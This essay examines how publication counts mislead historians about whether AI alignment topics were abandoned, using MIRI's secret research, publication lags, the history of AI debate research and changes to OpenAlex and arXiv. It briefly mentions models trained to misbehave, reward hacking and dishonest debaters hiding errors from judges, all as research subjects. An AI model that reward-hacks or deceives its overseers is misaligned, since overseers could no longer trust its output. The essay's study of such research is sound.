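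Delaney and colleagues warned that leaving out unpublished research was "potentially a significant limitation". To compensate, they considered whether reputation, regulation or the prospect of more useful products gave companies a reason to work on each category, regardless of what the companies had published. They then identified three categories that had few or no papers and where they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much: multi-agent safety, systems designed to be safe from the start, and "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour). This approach is sensible, but they used it to predict where companies would be slow to invest and did not measure what companies were doing in private.

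A fault in their code wrongly excluded some relevant arXiv papers from the original count. They explained the mistake publicly and completed a corrected version on 25 September 2024. Anyone who compared the faulty total with a later, correct one would have seen growth that came from repairing the code. A similar fault introduced partway through a series of counts would look like a decline in publications.

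This count is now out of date. It ends nine months before DeepMind's embargo was reported and covers too short a period to show much about trends. The Ioannidis study is newer and much broader, but it does not sort papers by alignment topic.

### The secret research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Outsiders can usually only guess what happened to a company's unpublished work. They know more about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced that its research would be secret and later said that the main project had gone badly.

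MIRI's first research agenda, published in 2014, concerned agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act when it is part of the world it reasons about. In 2017 MIRI began a second programme alongside the first. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, described the new directions only in outline in *2018 Update* (2018). One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, that would be easier to understand and align. Another was to work out parts of thinking in a form people could inspect. The researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell.

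Soares wrote that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. Under a new policy, most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

MIRI's reasons for not publishing had little to do with commerce. Soares thought that a better theory of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that it was hard to know in advance which ideas would do so. Researchers who worried about this had been avoiding whole areas of thought, and reported that they could think more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas, and wanted to spend the time on research instead of explanation. These priorities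 had already delayed a paper on his solution to the original version of a problem in the 2014 agenda. He promised to publish the paper soon, or at least "eventually."

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial costs. Recruiting researchers, getting criticism from outsiders, collaborating, and persuading donors that the work deserved support would all be harder. MIRI still expected to make faster progress overall. Soares wrote of the new directions that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

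Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was the theory, how they had carried it out, or the difficulty of the subject. MIRI wrote in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling back the new directions and looking for other approaches.

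Someone counting papers could not have told whether the project was active or abandoned. MIRI kept its technical results private while the project was under way, and there were still none to read after the leadership gave up on it. An absence of papers was about equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem was close to 1. A historian who had put the probability of abandonment at 30% would have left it at about 30% after seeing no papers.

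The papers MIRI did publish could also mislead readers about its main activity. In 2020 they included Scott Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames, a new way of describing an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where none of the reasoner's hypotheses is exactly true. MIRI cautioned that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". It later described its primary focus in 2017–2020 as its engineering-heavy research directions, though someone who saw only the publications would have thought it was theory of this kind.

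Even MIRI's own announcement did not establish abandonment as defined here. Some staff left, some turned to different experiments, and some set out to rescue the 2017 directions. Many, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. By the end of 2020, effort had declined steeply, but a few people were still at work. The announcement also did not cover the older agenda. At least one reader took it to mean that MIRI was moving away from the kind of research it had done before 2017, but was told that work on agent foundations was continuing.

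MIRI made a larger change in 2023, after a period in 2021–2022 when it had "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" and was reconsidering its strategy (MIRI, 2024). It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its new objectives, set out in 2024, were to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to continue some research. It expected policy and communications to take priority over research. A member of its communications team later said that MIRI still did some alignment research, though much less than before.

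MIRI published less about alignment for at least three reasons. From 2018 it withheld most of its results, in 2020 it cut back its largest project, and from 2023 it put policy and communications first. A fall in its publication count could come from any of these changes, but only the last two involved less alignment research. A historian has to read MIRI's own accounts to learn when each change happened.

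### Whether secrecy makes abandonment unprovable

One objection is that if researchers may be working in secret, a defender of any topic can always claim that they are. No absence of papers would count against that claim, so the word "abandoned" would have no use.

Secret research usually has some visible effects, so the objection usually fails. Organisations have to hire, and job advertisements describe the work. MIRI recruited software engineers in the same post that announced its secrecy. Its *2018 in Review* (2019) reported three new research staff, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and gave six to eight hires by the end of 2019 as the most likely outcome. Anyone following MIRI could tell, without seeing its results, that a programme involving a lot of Haskell was growing.

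Companies leave other traces of their research. A model's system card may describe a safety method that no paper has mentioned, and a later product may use it. Former employees talk about their work, as French-Owen did. Staff movements are also partly visible. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people at ten companies and to compare the specialisms of those who joined and those who left. Outsiders can learn a good deal from such sources without the access to companies' internal data that some researchers have proposed.

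The absence of such traces is evidence against hidden work but does not rule it out. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is still working on a topic in secret, and that such work would leave a visible trace within two years 90% of the time. Suppose also that there would be no trace without the work. If a careful search after two years finds nothing, the probability of hidden work falls to about 2%. If the work would leave a trace only half the time, the probability falls to about 11%.

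Traces of unpublished work don't always identify its topic. A job advertisement for an "alignment researcher", for example, doesn't say what the person will study. Traces are also better evidence that secret work exists than of when it stops. A historian who relied on MIRI's hiring plans of May 2019 would have had no sign that its leaders would lose hope in the project by the end of 2020, and might have thought the project healthy for a year too long.

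Anyone who claims that research is being hidden should also be able to say who is hiding it and why. A company has clear reasons to keep quiet about a method that improves its products, or about a flaw that attackers could exploit. It has much less reason to conceal a proof about idealised reasoners that no customer will use. By French-Owen's account, most of the safety work at OpenAI seemed to concern practical risks. If most of the unpublished work is of that kind, secrecy at OpenAI is weak evidence that research continues on a purely theoretical topic whose papers have stopped appearing. The employee who disputed French-Owen's remark would presumably agree, having said that the company had little research on existential risk to publish.

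MIRI does not fit this argument well, because its secret programme was far from any product. Soares guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in it. Secrecy was plausible because MIRI held the unusual belief that abstract ideas about alignment could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Few universities or companies have adopted a policy of withholding theory on those grounds. A historian who wants to explain silence on a theoretical topic by secrecy should therefore look for an organisation with a comparable reason. MIRI's reasons are easy to find because it published them at length.

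## Delays between doing research and publishing it

Even research that nobody keeps secret enters publication counts late. Publication lag is the time between finishing research and making it public. A constant publication lag shifts the whole series later without changing its shape, so the 2025 count might mostly cover work finished in 2024. Indexing lag is the time between an output's publication and its entry in a database. It lowers the counts for only the most recent years, and those counts rise as the database adds the missing papers.

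### Publication lag

In *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, Björk and Solomon (2013) compared the submission and publication dates of 20 recent articles from each of 135 journals. The average delay was 12.2 months, with 6.4 months for review and revision and 5.8 months between acceptance and publication.

| Discipline | Months from submission to publication |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | 8.9 |
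| Engineering | 9.3 |
| Biomedicine | 9.5 |
| Physics | 10.9 |
| Earth science | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 13.3 |
| Social science | 14.1 |
| Arts and letters | 14.2 |
| Business and economics | 17.7 |

The true delays are longer, because these figures start when the authors submitted to the journal that published the article. They leave out any time spent at journals that had already rejected it. The articles date from 2012 or earlier, when many journals still held accepted papers back for a printed issue. The seven journals in the sample that had been open access from the start took only about six months.

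NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, usually takes submissions in May and meets in December. ICML takes them around the end of January and meets in July. A paper accepted at the first attempt therefore waits about six or seven months, and a rejected one has to wait for another deadline. Many authors post a preprint in the meantime, which can shorten the delay to days.

The year a paper counts toward can depend on the corpus. A theoretical paper on debate by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras came out as a preprint in 2023 and at ICML in 2024. A yearly series that used conference dates through 2023 and preprint dates from 2024 would omit it.

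A change in the publication delay can also be mistaken for a change in how much research is being done. Björk and Solomon cite an earlier finding that the delay at one atmospheric science journal rose from 5.9 months in 1970 to 15.2 months in 1997. Spread over 27 years, that rise lowers the number of papers published by only about 3%. If it happened within two years, it would lower the number published in those years by almost 40%, even though researchers finished as much work as before. Company embargoes have the same effect.

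### Why some kinds of research are quiet for longer

The gap between two papers also includes the time it takes to do the research, which publication lag leaves out. A benchmark paper can be quick to produce because researchers run existing models on a fixed set of questions and a computer collects the answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that people are slow and expensive by comparison. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 75,000 decisions by language models but only 507 by people.

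Researchers have to recruit participants before they can run an experiment with them. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) needed freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about a story. They received 112 applications, gave 24 writers a paid qualification task and hired 14. They then recruited 194 other people to judge the arguments, over three rounds of data collection.

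Theory is slow for a different reason: nobody can predict how long it will take to find a proof. Proofs also take time to check, which may partly explain why the mathematics journals in Björk and Solomon's sample took 8.2 months to accept a paper, while the engineering journals took 5.0.

A historian who compares a theoretical topic with a benchmark topic over the same two years will therefore probably find fewer publications on the theoretical one, even if the same number of people worked on each.

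### The false fall at the end of a series

Suppose 20 papers on a topic appear every year, and a database holds all the older ones, 90% of last year's and 60% of this year's. A search covering the last four years returns 20, 20, 18 and 12 papers, which looks like an accelerating decline. A year later, the same search might return 20, 20, 20 and 18 for those four years, and 12 for the new one.

The simplest correction is to drop the last year of counts. In this example, the remaining counts of 20, 20 and 18 still suggest a small decline, so the historian should drop the last two years. But the series then no longer covers the recent past, which is usually the period in dispute.

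The historian can keep the recent data by comparing counts taken at the same point in each year, such as this year's count at the end of this year and last year's count as it stood at the end of last year. If the database fills at a steady pace, both counts are 12 and output has not fallen. If this year's output had really dropped to 12 papers, the database would hold only about 7 of them so far. This method requires either a saved copy of last year's search or a database that records when it added each entry.

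If a historian has good estimates of how complete each year's count is, they can also divide the counts by those estimates. For example, 18 / 0.9 and 12 / 0.6 both give 20.

### Papers that appear after the work has stopped

Publication delays can hide the abandonment of a topic as well as create a false appearance of it. If a team finishes one paper a month, each paper takes a year to come out, and the team stops for good at the end of 2024, it still publishes 12 papers in 2025, as many as if it had kept working. Its count falls to zero only in 2026. A steady count is therefore good evidence that the topic was active about one publication delay earlier.

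For the same reason, the date of the last paper is a poor guide to when the work ended. A historian who uses it to date the team's decision to stop will place that decision a year too late, and may connect it with the wrong event.

A paper can also come out after one of its authors has left the job where they did the work. According to a footnote in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Harri Edwards, one of the authors, did the work while at Google DeepMind. Someone who counted papers by author would credit Edwards with debate research in August 2026, when the paper came out, although Edwards's part in it was over by then. Papers on sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, also kept coming out after one team had lost interest in the method.

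### The publication history of debate

Debate is a useful case because its history includes several gaps in publication, and later papers make it possible to check what was happening during some of them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to debate before a human judge, but their one experiment used no human judges. Two programs competed to convince an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the contest raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), is dated 3 May.

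Carro and colleagues review the subject in their paper of October 2026. Sorted by year, the works on debate that they cite there form this series:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Research on debate continued from 2019 to 2021, although this list has no entries for those years. In February 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* called for experiments in which people play the part of the AI debaters, so that research would not have to wait for better models. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues then reported on such experiments, with paid contractors as participants, in the forum post *Writeup*. An observer who had only this list at the end of 2021 would have seen a proposal, a toy experiment and three empty years, and might reasonably have concluded that the idea had been abandoned.

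In a second post, *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how they had fixed several faults in the rules and then found one they could not fix, the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. The honest debater can only reply that some step is probably wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

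*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (December 2020) included a version of debate. The following April, Filan (2021) interviewed Beth Barnes, by then a researcher at OpenAI, about the experiments and a technique that might strengthen debate.

The observer would have been wrong about the field, but Barnes and Christiano may well have stopped running human debates at that point. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be a better way to pursue the next questions than more experiments on people, so stopping would have been a change of method. The gap in publications was also not entirely due to delay, since the results were public in a place the review doesn't cite.

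The next gap does not show in yearly totals because it falls between two papers from 2022. In April, Parrish and colleagues reported that reading arguments for both answers had not made their judges more accurate. They suspected that debaters might need to answer each other, so they added a round of counter-arguments. In October, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that this had not helped either.

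The list then has no human experiments of this kind for thirteen months. A historian writing in the summer of 2023 would have seen two negative results with nothing after them, and could easily have concluded that the topic had been abandoned.

Researchers at the same university were running pilots for the next experiment in the autumn of 2022, around the time the second negative result came out. They collected debates from February to August 2023 and posted the paper, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in November. This time the debaters were mostly students from the university's debating team, the judges could not read the story, and each debate went on until the judge ended it. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Samuel Bowman,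 an author of all three papers, gave a talk that December called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, in which he described debate between AI systems as the main agenda the group was pursuing in this direction.

The gap was longer in theoretical work. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, and the first protocol that Carro and colleagues cite as a way to mitigate them dates from 2025. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computation but forces an honest opponent to do far more. An observer in 2022 could have taken two years without a solution as a sign that theorists had given up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were publishing new theory on debate by 2023, so work on the wider subject was under way by then. It is harder to know whether anyone worked on obfuscated arguments in the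 meantime, and work on that problem may have paused.

Publication of research on training models to debate also paused. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* appeared in September 2024. The next training studies that Kenton and colleagues discuss are their own and one by another group, both from 2026. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a critic attacked its solutions before a weaker AI judge, and the critic made it harder for the model to get credit for wrong answers. At the start of 2026, an observer would have seen no new paper on training for more than a year, although two groups were quite possibly preparing papers during that time.

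Papers on debate more broadly still appeared during that time. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) set out the assumptions under which debate could support an argument that an AI system is safe. A historian who divides a topic more finely will find longer gaps between papers.

The series ends with a false fall, from seven works in 2025 to five in 2026. Carro and colleagues wrote before 2026 was over and could cite only what was available by then. They leave out four works from that year: their own paper; a study that Kenton and colleagues discuss; *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which tests debate against a cooperative alternative; and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, which came out in the same month as their own. Including these brings the 2026 count to nine. An equally thorough search would probably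 raise the 2025 count too, so the new figure does not prove growth, but it does remove the evidence of decline.

### Late citation

Some papers receive almost no citations for years and then a great many. The bibliometrician Anthony van Raan named them "sleeping beauties" in 2004. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues proposed a way to measure how long a paper had been neglected and how few citations it had received in that time. One of their examples was the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete, which physicists began to cite heavily only decades later.

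Late citation is different from late publication. The 1935 paper belongs in the count for 1935, however long physicists took to notice it. Citations measure the attention of later authors, and if those authors return to a question after decades, that is some evidence that the topic was dormant rather than abandoned. A historian who uses citations to measure recent activity will also see a false fall, because last year's papers have had little time to be cited.

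### How long a silence has to last

A gap in publications is weak evidence that a topic was abandoned unless it has lasted long enough that continued work would probably have produced a paper. Michael and colleagues needed about a year from their first pilots to a public paper, so a historian should expect a year without papers even from a team that starts a similar project the day after publishing its last one. Other designs are faster. Carro and colleagues had each participant read one debate written by Claude Opus 4.5, and their paper was out within eleven months of Anthropic releasing that model in November 2025. The historian should also measure the gap up to the last date for which the database is nearly complete, not up to the day of the search.

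The usual rate of publication matters too. If an active topic produces one paper a year on average, and the papers arrive at random, it will go a year without one about 37% of the time, two years about 14% and three years about 5%. For a topic that averages four papers a year, the chance of going nine months without one is also about 5%.

However, a few teams with long projects publish papers in clusters rather than at random, so long gaps are more common than these figures suggest. The list drawn from Carro and colleagues has no debate papers from 2019, 2020 or 2021, but they appear again after that. A better yardstick is the longest gap from which the topic, or one that uses similar methods, has already recovered. The current gap should exceed it by at least the time a new project takes from start to publication.

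By that standard, a historian who had only that list would have to wait more than four years before calling debate abandoned. Adding the forum posts and the 2020 overview shortens the longest gap to about a year and a half, so the historian could decide years sooner.

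## What databases and literature lists leave out

Including forum posts shortened the longest gap in debate research by more than half. Omissions can also make a whole field appear to shrink, as researchers in one study found in their own data.

### A false decline after 2019

For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues gathered alignment research from many kinds of source:

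| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Full-length manuscripts not on arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

These items are not all comparable, since a newsletter summary may describe a paper that is also in the collection, and forum posts are usually shorter than papers. But even among the full-length manuscripts, only 707 of 1,079, or about two-thirds, were on arXiv.

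Kirchner and colleagues charted the field's growth by counting only arXiv papers and forum posts. Their count rose from fewer than 20 items in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. But the number of arXiv papers had a "dramatic drop-off" after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising.

A historian could easily have explained the fall in publication counts. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, so perhaps researchers had switched from papers to posts. Or perhaps experimental work, which mostly went to arXiv, was dying out.

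Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the fall in their arXiv counts came from incomplete data. Their series of forum posts was nearly complete because they had copied the posts directly from the web in March 2022. For arXiv, they had started from a 2020 bibliography and added newer papers by hand, using two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own finds, but these additions did not keep up with what researchers were posting. If such a list held 80% of the papers from 2019 but only 20% of those from 2021, constant output would appear to fall by three-quarters.

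To find the missing papers, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a paper is to be alignment research. They gave it two sets of examples, the arXiv papers already in their collection and 1,679 papers that those cited but the collection did not include. A language model turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, and the classifier learned from 80% of the examples which patterns of numbers went with alignment research.

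On the remaining 20%, the classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means that, given a random alignment paper and a random paper that was merely cited, it scores the alignment paper higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was fairly hard because alignment researchers often cite papers on similar subjects. The classifier reliably rejected a set of 1,000 quantum physics papers.

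Kirchner and colleagues then ran the classifier on every paper in cs.AI, the arXiv section where most of the site's alignment papers appear. Most papers scored close to 0% and some close to 100%. The team kept those above 75%, a cutoff they chose by looking at the scores of forum posts and inspecting individual papers. Their table of sources lists 4,621 papers from this search, more than six times the original 707. With these papers added, the drop-off disappeared, and the arXiv count rose about as fast as the forum's.

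This correction is better evidence that the fall was false than that the new rise is accurate. Suppose 100 alignment papers appear in cs.AI every year while the whole section grows from 5,000 papers to 10,000. If the classifier accepts 70% of the alignment papers and 3% of the others, the count rises from 217 to 367 even though the number of alignment papers stayed the same. Reading a random sample of the accepted papers from each year would show how much of the rise came from papers accepted by mistake.

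The classifier probably also missed some new topics, since it was trained to recognize alignment research from a collection built around a 2020 bibliography. The age of that bibliography is therefore the most convincing reason to reject the decline, because it explains why the fall began when it did and why the forum series did not show it.

### Theory on the forum, experiments on arXiv

Kirchner and colleagues also used software to sort the papers and posts into five groups by how similar their text was. They labelled three groups theoretical: the foundations of alignment, human values, and AI governance. This theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum. The two applied groups, on AI systems that act in an environment and on systems that turn an input into an output, tended to appear on arXiv.

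A count that uses only arXiv misses theory posted elsewhere, so it understates the amount of theory. It will also get the trend wrong if theorists change where they post. Suppose theorists produce 30 outputs a year, and post 15 of them on arXiv before an online forum opens and 5 afterwards. The arXiv count falls by two-thirds. If experimenters post 27 of their 30 yearly outputs on arXiv throughout, a historian could conclude that the field had abandoned theory for experiments, even though each group was producing as much as before.

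Adding forum posts to paper counts creates another problem, because a post may contain a finished proof or a few paragraphs of speculation. So the 2,138 posts do not represent three times as much research as the 707 papers. It is safer to count each outlet separately over time and check whether the counts fall at the same time.

Kirchner and colleagues thought that using only arXiv and the forum was unlikely to bias their analysis strongly, because authors often cross-post or announce blog posts and reports on the forum. That reasoning does not apply to a study restricted to conference papers, such as Khanbayov and Kurban's, which has no comparable way to include work from elsewhere.

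Work that a company posts only on its own site is easy to miss for the same reason. Kirchner and colleagues collected ten articles from DeepMind's safety research blog separately from the arXiv papers. Anyone using arXiv to study a company should also read the company's own research pages for the same years.

### How topics disappear from lists

Survivorship bias occurs when people study only what survived a selection process and treat it as if it were everything. Reading lists are prone to it because someone has to decide whether to start a list, what to put on it, and whether to keep it up to date.

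People usually maintain a literature list because they care about its topic. If they lose interest or get busy, the list stops growing even if other researchers keep publishing. The date of the last entry therefore shows when the compiler stopped adding papers, which may not be when research on the topic ended.

Later reviewers select papers differently because they know which ideas turned out to matter. If researchers published ten papers on each of three methods in 2019 and only one method proved useful, a review written in 2026 might cite eight papers on that method and one on each of the others. A reader would think that hardly anyone had worked on the other two methods, and would miss that researchers may have abandoned them. Such reviews are also less likely to include the newest papers, because nobody yet knows which of them will matter.

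When a small organisation closes, its reports may also go offline because nobody is left to pay for hosting. This mostly removes older work, so a topic's early years look less active than they were. A real decline can then look smaller, or even like growth.

The annual survey of alignment research has left out an agenda by accident. Steven Byrnes studies how the human brain produces social instincts, in the hope of using the answer to align AI systems that learn in a brainlike way. The 2023 edition listed this agenda as "Social-instinct AGI", but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* did not include it among the live entries or on either of the two lists at the end. Byrnes mentioned this in a comment, adding that "you can't cover everything", and the compilers put the entry back.

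Byrnes had been working throughout. The comment linked to Byrnes's annual review, *My AGI safety research* (2024), which reports "lots" of progress on the main project. In 2025 the survey listed six outputs under "Brainlike-AGI Safety". That year Byrnes turned from neuroscience to the harder problem of applying it to alignment. The next annual review, *My AGI safety research* (2025), compares that work to wading through waist-deep mud.

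The compilers could correct the mistake quickly because Byrnes read the survey and replied. A university researcher who had never heard of the forum would not have replied. The compilers warned that some academic work was "unindexed and hard to discover". Another reader thought the list had also missed the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative.

*Methodology* reports that about 700 of the more than 2,000 links in the compilers' raw collection made it into the 2025 edition of the survey. Many of the rejected links were presumably irrelevant, so this ratio does not measure how much alignment research the survey covers. The compilers also found that the language model they used to sort links had "systematic omissions", so they later checked by hand.

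The compilers say they tried to include early-stage work but generally failed. They "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone could already write a paper about. The 2024 edition was organised by agenda, so it also left out exploratory research, or "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". If a group runs experiments for two years, decides that it has misunderstood the problem, and spends the next year discussing it in private documents, it could easily drop out of the survey when it is thinking hardest about the topic. The compilers caution that leaving out a paper or researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance".

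Lists can also contain invented details and duplicate entries. A reader who worked on one of the agendas in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found that the agenda's three listed outputs had invented titles, although the links were correct. The entry also cited a critique that seemed not to exist, at a placeholder address. In the 2024 edition's spreadsheet, another reader found the Center for AI Safety listed under its full name and again under its initials. Such mistakes can inflate one year's count, and correcting them the next year can look like a decline.

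### When a database changes

A historian who searches a large database instead of using reading lists still depends on the people who run it. Microsoft Academic Graph was a free database that Microsoft built using software that read web pages. In May 2021, Microsoft announced that it would retire the database (Microsoft Research, 2021). After 31 December that year, it stopped providing new data and access to old releases, though people who already had copies could keep using them.

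At least one study of AI safety, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on Microsoft Academic Graph along with five other sources, including arXiv and Web of Science. It examined work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want instead of specifying it directly). Anyone who extended the study past 2021 would have no Microsoft data for the new years, so the kinds of papers that only Microsoft had indexed would seem to stop in 2021.

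Many users moved to OpenAlex, a free database that launched the day after Microsoft's database closed. Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022), in *OpenAlex*, describe it as a "drop-in replacement". But a replacement can inherit old records without adding new ones at the same rate. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found this in OpenAlex's coverage of 734 Chinese-language journals. Coverage peaked around 2010 and was notably lower for recent years. More than 94% of the articles that OpenAlex did have came from Microsoft's database, and the number of articles had not grown much since that database closed.

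Someone counting these journals' articles in OpenAlex could therefore see a decline that had little to do with the journals. The figures do not apply directly to alignment research, much of which appears in English and outside journals, but the same problem could affect any outlets that Microsoft's software found and OpenAlex's does not.

Priem announced in *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex* (2025) that a complete rewrite of OpenAlex became the standard version on 4 November 2025. It added 190 million works, many of them datasets, software and other items from repositories.

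In *Walden* (2026), Haupka measured the effect by comparing a copy of OpenAlex from September 2025 with one from February 2026. Both comparisons below cover works published from 2018 to 2024, so the differences come from changes in the database, not from new research.

| Type of record | September 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | 1,331,331 | 768,808 | −42% |
| Repository | 7,095,230 | 45,439,269 | +540% |

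The number of journal articles changed much less, rising by 1.05% overall and by 3.2% for 2024, the most recent year in the comparison. Haupka grouped records by the type of their main source, so some of the missing conference papers may still be in OpenAlex under another type. A search limited to conferences would still miss them.

The missing conference records matter for alignment because machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Suppose a historian found 100 conference papers on a topic for 2023 in the old version of the database, then used the new version to look up 2024. If the topic lost records at the average rate of 42%, the search would return 58 papers for 2024 even though researchers had published another 100.

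Missing affiliations can also distort counts by institution. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (2025), Jahn examined more than 13 million articles from large commercial publishers and found that OpenAlex's data on where authors work had become less complete. This was probably mainly because publishers had not supplied enough of this data to Crossref, the registry from which OpenAlex takes it. Technical problems during OpenAlex's rewrite also seem to have contributed. A search for a laboratory's papers by its name would miss any with no affiliation recorded, so the laboratory would appear to be publishing less.

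A historian can avoid many of these errors by downloading the whole series on one day and recording the date. The date matters even within the new version, since OpenAlex updated it three times in January and February 2026. Saving a copy also matters, because OpenAlex (2025) offered an online tool for comparing the old and new data at launch but had taken it down by 13 December. Haupka could compare the two because the University of Göttingen library had kept a copy of the September data.

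### Changes in what arXiv accepts

The contents of arXiv depend on its rules as well as on what researchers want to post. In *Attention Authors* (31 October 2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article surveys other people's research, and a position paper argues for a view. 404 Media overstated the change when it reported that arXiv would no longer accept such papers, since researchers can still post them after they pass review.

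arXiv moderators used to accept these papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. arXiv said it changed this because language models had made papers without new results quick and easy to write.

The rule probably affects conceptual alignment research more than experiments. For example, the 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate sets out assumptions and an argument instead of reporting an experiment. It appeared before the rule, but a moderator might now treat a similar paper as a position paper. That paper would then have to wait for review by a journal or conference, which commonly takes six months or more. If reviewers rejected it, it might end up on the Alignment Forum.

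Suppose a topic produces ten arXiv papers a year, four of them position papers. If the rule requiring review before posting delays all four until the following year, the count falls to six for a year and then recovers. If two of the four never pass review, the count settles at eight. A historian can test whether the rule explains a fall by counting position papers and review articles separately from other papers. If papers reporting new results have fallen just as sharply, the rule is probably not the cause.

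arXiv introduced a broader restriction on 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle authors who use advanced AI tools. The site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. Each submitter may now make two submissions a month, and Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected submissions count towards that total.

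The limit will probably have little direct effect on alignment counts. It still allows 24 submissions a year, and most of the researchers in Kirchner and colleagues' data had published fewer than five items in total. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by having different members submit. A small team that leaves all its submissions to one person could reach the limit, but another member could then open an account and submit instead.

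The rise in submissions that led to the limit matters more for shares. Avasthi reports that submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold in two years. If arXiv accepted about the same fraction of submissions as before, a topic whose papers doubled over that period would have lost at least two-thirds of its share of the section. If the limit now slows the section's growth, the topic's share could recover without any change in the research.

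### How to check coverage

A historian can test a corpus for gaps by compiling a list of works known to be on the topic, searching the corpus for each title, and calculating the fraction found for each year. The list should come from sources other than the corpus, such as researchers' own publication pages, the Alignment Forum, company websites and the references in recent papers. If the fraction is steady from year to year, missing works cannot explain a fall in the count.

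Zhang and colleagues carried out a large check of this kind, comparing OpenAlex with the database of Wanfang Data, a Chinese company that sells access to journals and other research. One author worked at Wanfang and could use its full database. For the 734 journals, Wanfang had about 6.45 million articles and OpenAlex had about 1.55 million, or 24%. Coverage ranged from 9% in history and geography to 36% in aerospace, so good coverage of one topic is weak evidence of good coverage of another.

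They also found that a work can seem absent because of how it was searched for. When they matched articles by their individual identifiers, they found 192,108 that they had missed when matching by the number that identifies each journal. Most of these were linked to a journal record without a number. The historian should therefore search for a missing title in more than one way before deciding that the corpus lacks it. Duplicates cause the opposite error, because they can make a corpus look more complete than it is.

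To estimate recall as well, the historian runs the original search and sees how many of the known works in the corpus it returns.

A database's coverage of a topic can vary widely over a few years, as arXiv's coverage of debate does. Of four works on debate from 2019 and 2020, only the overview of 11 proposals is on arXiv. The others are *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which was published in the online journal *Distill*, and two forum posts by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues. Because arXiv does have the original 2018 proposal and both negative results from 2022, a search there would make the quiet period look much emptier than it was.

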